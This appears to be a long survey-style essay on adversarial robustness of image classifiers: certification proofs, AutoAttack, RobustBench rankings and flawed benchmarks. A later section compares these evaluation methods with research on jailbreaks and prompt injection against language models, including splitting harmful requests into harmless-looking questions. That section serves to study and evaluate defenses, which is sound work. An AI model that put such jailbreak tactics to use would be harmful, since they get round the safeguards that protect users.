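The network outputs "cat" when the score s is positive. At the input (0.6, 0.4), h₁ is 1.0, h₂ is 0.2 and s is 0.3, so the output is "cat". With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, x₁ lies between 0.55 and 0.65 and x₂ between 0.35 and 0.45. Adding the limits puts h₁ between 0.9 and 1.1, and subtracting opposite limits puts h₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. The score is therefore at least 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.1, which proves that the output is "cat" for all of the infinitely many inputs in the ball. The proof takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

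With a budget of 0.1, the same calculation puts h₁ between 0.8 and 1.2 and h₂ between 0 and 0.4, so the lower bound on the score is −0.1. The proof fails even though the network is robust. Inside this ball x₁ never drops below x₂, so the score simplifies to 2x₂ − 0.5, which is never less than 0.1. The interval calculation gave a lower value because it combined the lowest h₁, which requires x₁ = 0.5, with the highest h₂, which requires x₁ = 0.7, and no single input can have both values of x₁. In a deep network such errors build up from layer to layer.

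Intervals suit ℓ∞ because the ℓ∞ ball is a box, with separate limits for each pixel. Using them for an ℓ2 ball would require enclosing the ball in a box first. For a photograph with 150,528 values, the corners of that box are 388 times as far from the original as the edge of the ball. Mangal and colleagues report that a yearly competition for verification software used only ℓ∞ limits. They knew of no method that had certified a nontrivial share of inputs under ℓ2 for adversarially trained networks of the size used there without control over the training.

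### The cost of an exact answer

An exact method would settle the case that the intervals left open, either by proving that the ball contains no error or by finding one. Each neuron of this kind is either on, and passes its total along, or off, and outputs zero. Once the state of every neuron is fixed, the network is linear and the worst change is easy to find. But if k neurons can switch state inside the ball, there may be 2^k combinations to consider, which is over a billion for 30 neurons.

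Clever software can skip many combinations, but probably not enough in every case. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the exact problem is NP-complete. No known method solves all large cases of such problems in a manageable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. In one competition that Mangal and colleagues cite, which used a small adversarially trained network, the best programs took up to five minutes per image and finished on at most 80% of the images. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, put the limit of exact methods at networks with about 100,000 activations, and only if training had restricted what the network could represent.

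The norm-bounded problem can be stated in one line, but nobody can measure exact robust accuracy for a large, general network. Published figures are bounds on it, with attacks giving an upper limit and proofs a lower one. Mangal and colleagues conclude that certification is mainly useful when it guides training, because training can then favor networks on which a quick, crude proof succeeds.

### Proof by limited sensitivity

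A network's Lipschitz constant K is the largest ratio of a change in its output to the change in its input that caused it. If the sign of a two-class network's score f(x) decides the class, an attacker has to move the score by at least |f(x)| to change the answer, and so has to move the input by at least |f(x)|/K. With a score of 0.6 and K = 2, the certified radius is 0.3, meaning that no smaller perturbation can change the class. Once K is known, a single run of the network gives both the prediction and its certified radius.

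K is hard to find. Multiplying the constants of the separate layers gives an upper limit, but it can be far too high. Suppose one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the limit is 4, but together they return every input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. Designers avoid this problem by using layers that preserve distances, such as rotations, for which the product is accurate. They then train the network to produce large scores without stretching anything. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), describes ten years of such designs, which have narrowed the gap between measured and proven robustness.

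### Proof by adding noise

Randomized smoothing works with a network of any size and design. Cohen and colleagues took an ordinary classifier f and built a second one, g, from it. To classify an image, g adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies, runs f on each, and returns the most common answer. If f gives the top class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, no change shorter than R in ℓ2 can alter the answer of g, where

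$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the converted values are 2.33 and −2.33, so R is about 1.16.

The proof considers the worst classifier f that would be consistent with those probabilities. When an attacker shifts the image by δ, he shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. With two classes, the f that suffers most has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Even for that f, the top class keeps a probability of

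$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

In the example, a shift of length 1 lowers the probability from 0.99 to about 0.63, which is still a majority. The probability falls to one half at a shift of length 1.16.

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. This took 110 seconds for an ImageNet photograph, and each certificate had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Sampling also limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ, even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, and raising σ makes the copies harder to classify. On 500 ImageNet photographs, the smoothed classifier was correct and certified at radius 0.5 on 49%, while its ordinary accuracy was 67%. At radius 3, with more noise, the figures were 12% and 44%.

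The group also proved that if nothing is known about f except these probabilities, the set of changes that g provably withstands is exactly an ℓ2 ball. Because Gaussian noise produces this ball, the proof technique determines the threat model, and nobody has to argue that ℓ2 distance matches an attacker's abilities or human eyesight. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to avoid this restriction by using noise that is stronger in some directions than others.

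An ℓ2 certificate of radius R also covers an ℓ∞ ball, but only one of radius R/√n, where n is the number of input values. For R = 0.5, that radius is 2.3 brightness levels on a CIFAR-10 image and a third of a level on a 224×224 photograph. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports that this conversion still achieved state-of-the-art certified ℓ∞ results.

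Researchers have since proved robustness for shapes that aren't norm balls. Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional ℓp Threat Models*, certified classifiers for p below 1, where the ℓp formula no longer defines a norm. With p = 1/2, two changes of size 1 to different pixels add up to a change of size 4, though a true norm would allow at most 2. Their classifier receives only an interval containing each pixel's value, and the dividing lines between intervals are placed at random. A change can affect the answer only when a dividing line falls between a pixel's old and new values, and they mixed narrow and wide intervals to make the chance of that fit the chosen p. For ordinary 8-bit images they could average over all the placements exactly, so the certificates hold with certainty, even on ImageNet. The method also covers ℓ0, in the limit p = 0.

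Levine and Feizi published their proof while noting that attacks with p below 1 "have yet to emerge in practice". They called their defense proactive and suggested that limits with p below 1 might describe physical attacks that replace some pixels and slightly affect others.

### What certified accuracy guarantees

Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly and for which it also has a proof of robustness at radius ε. Mangal and colleagues proved what this figure means for a deployed model. Let D be the distribution of ordinary inputs, and let D′ be any distribution that an attacker can produce by moving each input by at most ε. Then

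$$\text{certified accuracy on } D \;\le\; \text{accuracy on } D'$$

If a model has a certified accuracy of 60%, an attacker confined to the ball can't push its expected accuracy below 60%, even with an attack that nobody has invented yet. Accuracy measured against known attacks doesn't guarantee this. Researchers have to estimate certified accuracy from a test set, but with 10,000 test images, a standard inequality puts the true figure at most about 1.2 percentage points below the measured one, with 95% confidence.

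The theorem assumes that inputs with different true labels are at least 2ε apart and that the true label is constant within ε of every ordinary input. In the proof, the second assumption implies that the altered input has the same true label as the original, so a correct and certified prediction stays correct anywhere in the ball.

Mangal and colleagues say that the separation of the classes makes the second assumption feasible, but it can still be false. The hand-edited MNIST digits showed that the label can change inside the ball even when the classes are well separated, and where it does, a certificate guarantees a wrong answer.

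A deployed model can also try to certify each prediction and decline to answer when the proof fails. The defender then sees only the altered input, but if the original is within ε of it, the original lies inside the certified ball and the model would have given it the same answer. This guarantee doesn't depend on the true labels, so it means that the attacker's change didn't affect the answer, not that the answer is correct.

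### Whether anything else can be specified

Mangal and colleagues also argue that proofs should use norm balls because a proof needs an exact description of the inputs it covers, and nobody can give one for "images that mean the same thing". A second neural network could assess similarity, but it would be opaque and perhaps unreliable, and an attacker might fool it and the classifier together. They conclude that any certificate based on such a network would be unsound.

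That conclusion seems too strong. A trained similarity network is a well-defined function, so a proof about every image within a certain distance, as the network measures it, could be correct. The proof would be hard to find, and the images it covered might not match what people consider similar, but the ℓp ball has that second problem too.

Their argument also doesn't apply only to norm balls around pixels. Mangal and colleagues describe certificates for rotations, where the proof covers every angle up to a limit. That set is just as exact, yet it contains changes that are very large in any pixel norm. The argument establishes that a proof requires some formal set, but it can't show that an attacker will stay inside the set or that the set contains the changes a user cares about. A researcher who picks the ball because the calculations work has a good reason to study it, but no evidence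 yet that the result applies to a particular system.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained the largest networks so far with built-in Lipschitz limits. Earlier designs rarely exceeded 32 million parameters. LipNeXt reaches two billion because its training procedure adjusts the distance-preserving layers directly and avoids much of the computationally heavy correction that others needed. The table compares it with BRONet (Lai et al., 2025) and the smoothed classifiers of 2019, with all radii in ℓ2. Both CIFAR-10 networks and the ImageNet version of BRONet were also trained on synthetic images.

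| Dataset and radius | Model | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | BRONet | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 108/255 | BRONet | 87.2% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 108/255 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | BRONet | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, 1 | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% |
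| ImageNet, 1 | Smoothing (2019) | 57% | 37% |

Despite the progress, these radii are tiny. Changing 1,296 of a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,072 values by one brightness level produces an ℓ2 change of 36/255. In a 224-pixel photograph, 1,296 values are less than 1% of the total. Changing every value by one level, which nobody would see, has an ℓ2 size of about 55/255 on a CIFAR-10 picture and 388/255 on a 224-pixel photograph. The CIFAR-10 certificates at 108/255 cover a change of that size, but those at 36/255 don't, and none of the ImageNet certificates in the table cover the equivalent change to a photograph.

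Size helped less than the headline result suggests. On ImageNet at radius 36/255, LipNeXt's certified accuracy was half a percentage point higher than that of a BRONet with less than a twentieth as many parameters, though that BRONet was trained with the extra images and LipNeXt was not. At radius 1, the 2019 smoothed classifier still has higher certified accuracy than LipNeXt. However, its certificates are only probabilistic, and it was tested on 500 photographs, each of which took nearly two minutes to certify. A LipNeXt certificate is certain and needs one run of the network.

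### Bounded changes inside language models

Jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to ignore its safeguards, don't fit the norm ball. The model should refuse to produce harmful content whatever the prompt, so an attacker doesn't have to stay close to an original input. Rando and colleagues see no meaningful bound that could replace the ℓp limit. Gradient methods are also harder to apply to text, because an attacker can swap one word for another but can't move a word by 0.01 in the direction that raises the loss. Rando and colleagues describe automated search over prompts as close to random search, and say that human experts often find the best attacks.

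Inside the model, however, each piece of a word becomes a list of continuous numbers called an embedding, and every layer computes new lists from the previous ones. A researcher can add a change δ to any of these lists, limit its norm to ε, follow the gradient, project back to the ball, and train the model against the result. The min-max problem then has the same form as it did for images. Rando and colleagues list this "virtual" adversarial training in a model's latent space among existing defenses for language models.

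Researchers have returned to the norm ball because it makes the search for attacks easy, even though it doesn't describe what a real attacker can do. Someone who can only type prompts can't add δ to a hidden layer. Most points in a ball around an embedding correspond to no text, and a jailbreak that uses role-play or a long conversation may produce activations far outside the ball. Training against the ball could still help if the failures it exposes resemble those that real prompts cause, but that has to be tested on real prompts.

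A budget inside the network is also harder to interpret than a budget on pixels, because pixel values have a fixed range, while a network can often change the scale of its activations. When Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed the hidden layers of image classifiers in 2014, networks with unbounded activations learned to make those activations very large. If typical activations grow from 1 to 100, a change of 0.1 shrinks from 10% of their size to 0.1%, and the network withstands it without becoming more robust in any useful sense. The group found that perturbing the input usually worked better. Rotating the hidden activations solved the scaling problem but helped the network generalize much less than perturbing the input did.

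## A fixed budget makes defenses comparable

Suppose one group reports that its network classifies 60% of attacked photographs correctly, and another reports 50%. If the first group allowed ℓ∞ changes of 4/255 and the second allowed 8/255, nobody can tell which network is more robust. If both used the same photographs, norm and budget, the network with 60% is more robust, provided both groups attacked as hard as they could.

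A fixed budget also makes a robustness claim easy to refute, since a single perturbation within the budget that causes a misclassification is enough. On a test set of 10,000 images, each additional image that a critic gets the model to misclassify this way lowers the claimed robust accuracy by 0.01 percentage points.

Carlini and colleagues turned this idea into rules for both sides. Defenders have to state their threat model, and attackers have to stay within it to refute the defense. If a paper claims robustness to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, an adversarial example with a small ℓ∞ size but an ℓ2 size of 3 doesn't refute the claim, because the claim doesn't cover changes that large. The example may still show that the defense has little practical use.

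A norm bound limits how much an attacker can change an image but leaves the attacker free to find that change by any method. This fits the position of Carlini and colleagues, who reject threat models that allow 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000, because few real attackers would face such a limit.

Mądry and colleagues had already released their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks as public challenges, asking other researchers to attack them within the stated budgets. The networks held up well. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) lists reported accuracies of 89.62% for the MNIST network and 47.04% for the CIFAR-10 network. The paper's stronger attacks lowered these to 88.50% and 44.04%.

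Comparing defenses doesn't require a norm, since a fixed range of rotations would work equally well. Comparability therefore better explains why researchers kept using the norm ball than why they first chose it. Once most published scores use a budget of 8/255, a group that tests against something else can't compare its result with those scores.

### Scores that were too high

By 2018, Gilmer's group had counted 18 defenses that later work found weaker than reported. Carlini and colleagues estimated that for every ten papers proposing defenses, there was only one that set out to re-evaluate earlier defenses. Checking was slow partly because many groups didn't release their code. In one re-evaluation, the researchers spent five times longer rebuilding the defenses than attacking them.

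A weak attack makes a defense look better than it is, and the defense itself can weaken the attack by accident. Projected gradient descent usually follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which depends on the probability the network gives each class. Suppose a network gives a photograph a score of 300 for "cat", 100 for "dog" and 50 for "horse". The probability of "dog" is then about 10⁻⁸⁷, which a computer at ordinary precision rounds to zero. The gradient also becomes zero, so the attack has no direction to follow and the network seems robust. Dividing all the scores by 100 doesn't change which class the network predicts, but it raises the probability of "dog" to 11%, and the attack works again.

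Croce and Hein found this problem in a real CIFAR-10 network from 2019. It classified 81.30% of unaltered images correctly, and still 79.67% under an attack on the cross-entropy loss. Dividing its scores by a constant was enough to expose most of the weakness. They also designed a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores:

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example, the loss is −200/250, or −0.8, both before and after the division by 100. An attack that raises the loss above zero has changed the prediction. With this loss, the attack reduced the network's accuracy to 41.16%.

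Some bad evaluations give themselves away. A stronger attacker can always do what a weaker one does, so if a network scores higher against the stronger attacker, the attack must have failed to use its advantage. Carlini and colleagues recommend several checks based on this:

- An attack with many steps should succeed at least as often as one with a single step.
- Success should rise with the budget, and reach 100% when the budget has no limit.
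- An attacker who can see the network's gradients should do at least as well as one who can't.
- Doubling the number of steps should make no difference, or the search stopped too early.

The dataset limits how high any defense can score. On MNIST, the median ℓ2 distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, so no network can have a higher median distance from a digit to the nearest image it misclassifies.

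Carlini and colleagues also ask researchers to combine attacks image by image. Suppose that, out of ten images, one attack fools a network on images 1 to 3 and another on images 3 to 6. The network's accuracy is 70% against the first attack and 60% against the second, but 40% against an attacker who can try both.

### A standard attack

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which users can run without tuning. Two are versions of projected gradient descent, one with the cross-entropy loss and one with a new loss. Both start with steps of twice the budget, and when progress slows, they halve the step size and continue from the best point found so far. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients. AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds.

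Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from recent papers, excluding randomized defenses. It found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported for all but one network, and that one differed by only 0.03 points. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. The table shows why they wanted four attacks, giving the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 networks, in percent, at budgets of 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031.

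| Defense | Cross-entropy loss | New loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Neural level sets | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| Jacobian regularization | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |

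On the k-winners-take-all network, Square Attack did better than every attack that used gradients, which is one of the warning signs Carlini and colleagues describe. FAB failed on every image the network had classified correctly. Another network's accuracy was 89.48% against the cross-entropy attack and 0% against the attack that used the new loss.

The new measurements also changed the ranking of the defenses. Among the 25 networks tested on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the one with the highest reported accuracy, 68.7%, scored 36.45% when retested. This put it more than 7 points behind Mądry and colleagues' network, which it had led by more than 20 points in the published figures. Those figures were not comparable despite the shared budget, because each group had chosen its own attack.

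### RobustBench and the defenses it excludes

The same approach underlies a public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) introduced in *RobustBench*. Its maintainers run AutoAttack themselves on each submitted network. For CIFAR-10 they use budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, and for ImageNet 4/255 in ℓ∞. They don't accept three kinds of defense:

- Networks whose gradients are zero, for instance because they round their inputs. Attacks on them need a custom substitute for the gradient.
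- Networks that use randomness. The same image can get different answers on different runs, so even the definition of robust accuracy changes.
- Networks that solve an optimization problem for each input. Computing a gradient through that process is very difficult or very expensive.

Croce and colleagues say that such defenses often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust, and that no standard test works reliably on them. They excluded these defenses to keep the ranking reliable, which leaves out some with real merits. Randomized smoothing, for example, comes with a proof of robustness but doesn't qualify because it uses randomness.

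Relying on a standard attack also conflicts with the advice of Carlini and colleagues, who say that running existing attacks at their default settings is not enough. They want each evaluator to study the defense and design an attack against it. That takes time and skill, and two evaluators may do it differently, so the results are harder to compare. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses. RobustBench also invites custom attacks, and lists both the AutoAttack score and the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

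The second column has mattered at the top of the table. A method called MeanSparse adds an extra operation to a trained network. It raised the AutoAttack score of the best CIFAR-10 network from 73.71% to 75.28%, which would have put it first. An attack that replaced the added operation with a smooth approximation when computing gradients lowered the score to 73.10%, below that of the network without MeanSparse. Similarly, a 2021 defense added a new kind of layer to a network with 66.56% robust accuracy. The modified network scored 71.28% on AutoAttack, but images prepared against the original network helped lower that to 64.20%. A defense can gain several points on AutoAttack by disrupting the attack, whether or not its designers intended this.

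Attacks can also fit the benchmark too closely. Before RobustBench, researchers usually tested new attacks on public networks from Mądry's group and one other group. Croce and colleagues suspected that this repeated testing had specialized some attacks to those networks.

### From 44% to 74%

Researchers can follow progress over several years when the dataset, budget and attack stay the same. After the work of Mądry and colleagues, the main advances on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 came from papers by Carmon, Gowal, Rebuffi, Wang, Peng and then Bartoldson, each with coauthors. The scores are the lowest that RobustBench lists for each network.

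| Year | First author | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Additional training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry | 44.04% | 87.14% | None |
| 2019 | Carmon | 59.53% | 89.69% | Unlabelled photographs |
| 2020 | Gowal | 65.87% | 91.10% | Photographs |
| 2021 | Rebuffi | 66.56% | 92.23% | Photographs |
| 2023 | Wang | 70.69% | 93.25% | 50 million synthetic |
| 2023 | Peng | 71.07% | 93.27% | 50 million synthetic |
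| 2024 | Bartoldson | 73.71% | 93.68% | 300 million synthetic |

Much of the gain came from data. The best network on the leaderboard trained without additional images, real or synthetic, has a robust accuracy of 58.09%. That is 14 points above the 2017 network, so the other 16 points have so far required more images. The 2020 paper allows a more direct comparison because it lists two networks of the same design, which scored 65.87% with additional photographs and 57.14% without them.

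Computing power mattered as well. The usual ten-step attack on each training image makes a training step about nine times as expensive as an ordinary one. Bartoldson and colleagues used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train their best network. They also used the shared score to predict how results depend on resources. After hundreds of training runs, they fitted the loss L of a network with N adjustable parameters, trained on D images of ideal quality, with

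$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, but E stays the same. According to the fit, the previous leader was too large for the number of images it had trained on. The group then used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, and its robust accuracy was about a point higher. Predictions like this are only possible if hundreds of networks are evaluated on the same test.

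The fit also predicts that further progress will be slow. The group estimates human performance on the attacked images at about 90%. A network would need roughly 10³⁰ operations to match that, which would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available.

In April 2026, the leaderboard still had no CIFAR-10 entry from 2025 or 2026. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also lists the 2024 network as first. One likely reason is the cost of further gains, and many researchers have moved to language models. People may also have stopped submitting results, so the lack of new entries is weak evidence that nobody has done better.

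The 73.71% score also somewhat understates the network's robustness, because some of the attacked images no longer show their labelled class. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the 727 images they judged invalid, which raises their network's score to 79.49%. Removing the same images would be a doubtful way to rank other networks. The group looked for invalid images only among those its own network had misclassified, so removing them can only raise that network's score, and an attack on a different network would make different images invalid.

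### One norm and one radius

Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to think carefully about any ℓp bound and justify it. A leaderboard makes researchers less likely to do so, since a paper that uses a different budget loses its place in the ranking. RobustBench takes its budgets from earlier literature. It even marks networks whose designers used 0.031 (7.9/255) instead of 8/255.

A defense that ranks high at the standard budget may not rank high at another. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares two fast training methods on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. Their robust accuracy was almost equal at 8/255 (22.68% and 22.93%), but at 32/255 the first method had 0% and the second 3.46%. A budget that large can change what people see, so the result is weak evidence about useful robustness, but it shows that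 methods with similar accuracy at 8/255 can fail differently.

The choice of norm matters more. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 networks from the leaderboard under several norms and reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points. This gap doesn't prove that the networks' order changes, since they might all lose the same amount. But the order clearly reversed among the networks of Laidlaw and colleagues. The one trained against ℓ∞ changes won easily on the ℓ∞ ball but lost by a wide margin when the attacker could also use other kinds of change.

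A ranking by robust accuracy also doesn't reflect accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary networks of the same design and found that the robust ones were 4.8 to 7.8 points less accurate on unaltered images. RobustBench lists both figures but sorts the table by robust accuracy.

### Averages over different attackers

A benchmark can test several norms in case one is too narrow, but averaging the results measures robustness to an attacker who picks attacks at random, which no real attacker would do. DEEPSEC, a 2019 benchmark, reported such an average. About half of its attacks were ℓ∞, 45% were ℓ2 and 5% were ℓ0. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, Carlini (2019) points out that a reported robustness of 60% therefore describes an attacker who picks a norm at random with those probabilities,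 then picks one of the attacks for that norm at random, and fails 60% of the time.

An average like this can favour the wrong defense. Suppose defense A stops 80% of ℓ∞ attacks and 20% of all others, while defense B stops 45% of every kind. With DEEPSEC's proportions, A averages 50% and B averages 45%. But an attacker who can choose the attack will use ℓ2 against A and succeed 80% of the time, compared with 55% against B. The averages also depend on the benchmark's mix of attacks. If only 30% of them were ℓ∞ attacks, A's average would fall to 38%, below B's.

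DEEPSEC also tested defenses against attacks that their designers had never claimed to stop. For example, it used ℓ0 and ℓ1 attacks on models adversarially trained against ℓ∞ changes below 0.031. Such a test can be informative if clearly described, but it doesn't show that the defense failed at its stated task. On CIFAR-10, DEEPSEC used ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, three and six times the usual size. Some of its tests went up to 0.6, where an attacker can replace any image with a faint version of any other.

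DEEPSEC also had errors unrelated to mixed norms. It prepared its attacks on undefended networks and replayed them against the defended ones, so the attacks were not aimed at the defenses. Some of its code was also faulty. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, DEEPSEC reported that the fast gradient sign method succeeded 30.4% of the time, while a new implementation succeeded 66% of the time on the same network. In one table, an attacker with a budget of 0.6 succeeded less often than one with 0.2, although a larger budget should never make an attacker less successful.

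These failures are not a reason to avoid testing several norms. Researchers can report robust accuracy for each norm separately, or count an image as safe only if the network withstands every kind of attack on it. Laidlaw and colleagues did the latter. Their figure still describes a possible attacker, one who can use any of the methods and chooses the best one for each image.

### Jailbreaks without a budget

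Research on jailbreaks gives some idea of what happens without a fixed budget. In a paper first published in February 2025, Rando and colleagues argue that jailbreak researchers can't properly track their progress. They call the ℓp problem a "toy" that researchers have largely failed to solve in a decade, but credit it with allowing quantitative comparisons between methods.

Jailbreak researchers have no bound on the attacker's prompts, and they haven't agreed on which prompts count as attacks. If a user asks a model to repeat harmful text from the prompt and it does, the output is harmful but reveals no new weakness. If one group counts this as a success and another doesn't, their success rates measure different things.

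Measuring the output is also harder than checking a label. Researchers commonly use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Some judges flag every answer that isn't a refusal, even if it contains nothing dangerous. If a defense uses a filter that resembles the judge, it will block almost everything the judge would flag and get a nearly perfect score, while harmful answers the judge misses still get through. Companies also often update their models without announcing it, so a second group may unknowingly test a different system.

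Rando and colleagues discuss four objections to their view:

- The field may simply be working on the right problem at last. Researchers could invent toy versions of jailbreaking, such as attacks limited to a prefix of fixed length, but have mostly preferred to study what real attackers can do.
- Jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a model should never explain how to build a bomb, whereas an image classifier has to say "guacamole" for some images and not for others. The group replies that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, so "never" is hard to define and to test.
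- Layers of filters and monitoring may reduce failures enough. The group agrees that they protect users, but worries that complicated and secret systems prevent outsiders from testing them thoroughly.
- Newer models are harder to attack. The group accepts that this is probably true of typical attacks, but says that most models still produce harmful text under the strongest ones.

The first objection is the most serious for the norm ball because it implies that comparability is worth giving up. A rough estimate of a real danger may be more useful than a precise ranking on a toy problem. Rando and colleagues partly agree. They accept vague definitions in papers that demonstrate a real and immediate harm, but recommend narrow, formal problems for papers that aim at scientific understanding.

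Their comparison only partly supports the fixed budget, because jailbreaks differ from image attacks in several ways at once. Even if researchers agreed that an attacker may add at most 20 words to a harmful request, they would still need someone to judge the answers, a model that stays the same, and a search that finds the worst 20 words. Two other areas in the paper separate these difficulties. In prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, success is often easy to check, for instance by seeing whether the model sent an email. But the attacks are unbounded, and the group considers a standard toy problem inherently difficult to create. Membership inference, which tries to determine whether a certain text was in a model's training data, avoids the problem of unbounded attacks, but its results are still hard to define and reproduce.

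Jailbreak claims can also be refuted. If a company claims that its model never gives instructions for a bomb, one successful prompt proves it wrong. But almost every model fails on some prompt, so nearly all of them fail the worst-case test, and it can't be used to rank them. A fixed budget makes it possible to measure degrees of robustness. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with no limit can defeat every network, but with a budget of 8/255, one network resists attack on 44% of the images and another on 74%.

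A limit of 20 added words could provide the same kind of scale for jailbreaks. Developers would then have a reason to train their models against short additions, and scores could rise even if the models didn't get better at resisting attacks that use role-play or long conversations.

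## Robustness in a small ball as a minimum requirement

People who accept that real attackers don't stay inside the norm ball can still defend research on it. They reason that a model that fails when an attacker can change each pixel only slightly will also fail when the attacker can do more, so a secure model must at least be robust inside the ball. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small ℓp changes "necessary but not sufficient".

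This reasoning puts a limit on how secure a model can be, but it doesn't support the claim that raising accuracy inside the ball also makes models more robust in general.

### Accuracy against a stronger attacker

Let B(x) be the norm ball around an image x, and let A(x) be the set of images that a stronger attacker can produce from x. "Stronger" means here that he can make every change in the ball and perhaps others, such as rotations:

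$$B(x) \subseteq A(x)$$

Suppose a model classifies every image in A(x) correctly. It then classifies every image in B(x) correctly too, because each of those images is also in A(x). So if the model withstands the stronger attacker on a test image, it also withstands an attacker confined to the ball. Counting over all the test images gives

$$\text{accuracy against the stronger attacker} \;\le\; \text{accuracy in the ball}$$

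If a model withstands every change in the ball on only seven of ten images, the stronger attacker can use a change from the ball to defeat it on the other three. The model can therefore withstand this attacker on at most seven images, and possibly on none.

Because robustness in the ball is only a minimum requirement for security, a model's accuracy there is an upper bound on its accuracy against the stronger attacker. A low figure is therefore more informative than a high one. If accuracy in the ball is 20%, the model can withstand the stronger attacker on at most 20% of images, but if it is 95%, the model may withstand that attacker on anywhere from 0% to 95%.

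Robust accuracy measured with known attacks is never lower than the true accuracy within the ball, so it is also an upper limit on accuracy against an attacker who can make other changes as well. Certified accuracy may be lower than the true accuracy within the ball, so it gives neither an upper nor a lower limit for that attacker. For example, a proof that a model classifies 60% of images correctly under every perturbation in the ball guarantees nothing about its accuracy when the attacker can also rotate the images.

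### When the limit doesn't apply

The proof assumes that the same label is correct for every image the attackers can produce. If the ball around a 3 contains an image that people read as an 8, as some MNIST balls do, answering "8" for that image counts as an error under the usual score. A model that agreed with people on every possible image might score 90% in the ball, although no attacker could make it give a wrong answer.

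The proof also assumes that the stronger attacker can make every change in the ball. Malware authors often can't, because they can't set a detector's input features independently and still have a program that runs and does its damage. Some combinations of features in the ball may correspond to no working program, and a detector that errs only on those is safer than its accuracy over the ball suggests.

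Physical objects raise the same difficulty. Someone who wears patterned glasses can change the colours around his eyes a lot, but he can't brighten one patch of the wall behind him by two levels. His changes are too large for the ball, which consists mostly of changes he can't make. A face-recognition model with 30% accuracy in the ball might therefore withstand the glasses on 80% of faces.

Mangal and colleagues describe the norm-bounded threat model as both too weak, because real attackers don't obey the limit, and too strong, because it gives the attacker complete control over the input.

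An attacker may also fail to find a change that he could make. Researchers usually compute ball accuracy with full knowledge of the model, so an attacker who gets ten attempts and sees only the model's answers may do less damage than the score implies. The limit fits best when the attacker can study the model beforehand and submits digital files, which let him set every pixel value and also crop, rotate or draw on the picture.

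### Other minimum requirements

The proof requires only that the stronger attacker can make every change in the norm ball, so robustness to any other set of changes available to that attacker is also a minimum requirement. If the set contains only the unaltered image, the requirement is ordinary accuracy, so robust accuracy can never exceed it. If the set contains rotations, accuracy under those rotations gives another upper limit. The most useful test for a given attacker is the one that lowers the model's accuracy most, and that may not be the norm ball.

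Gilmer and colleagues proposed their own minimum requirement, that a model withstand an attacker with no expertise who alters images at random. They called this a necessary step towards withstanding an expert who can make the same kinds of change. Researchers can measure accuracy on random changes by applying them and counting the errors. Since this doesn't involve searching for the worst change, nobody can later overturn the result with a better search.

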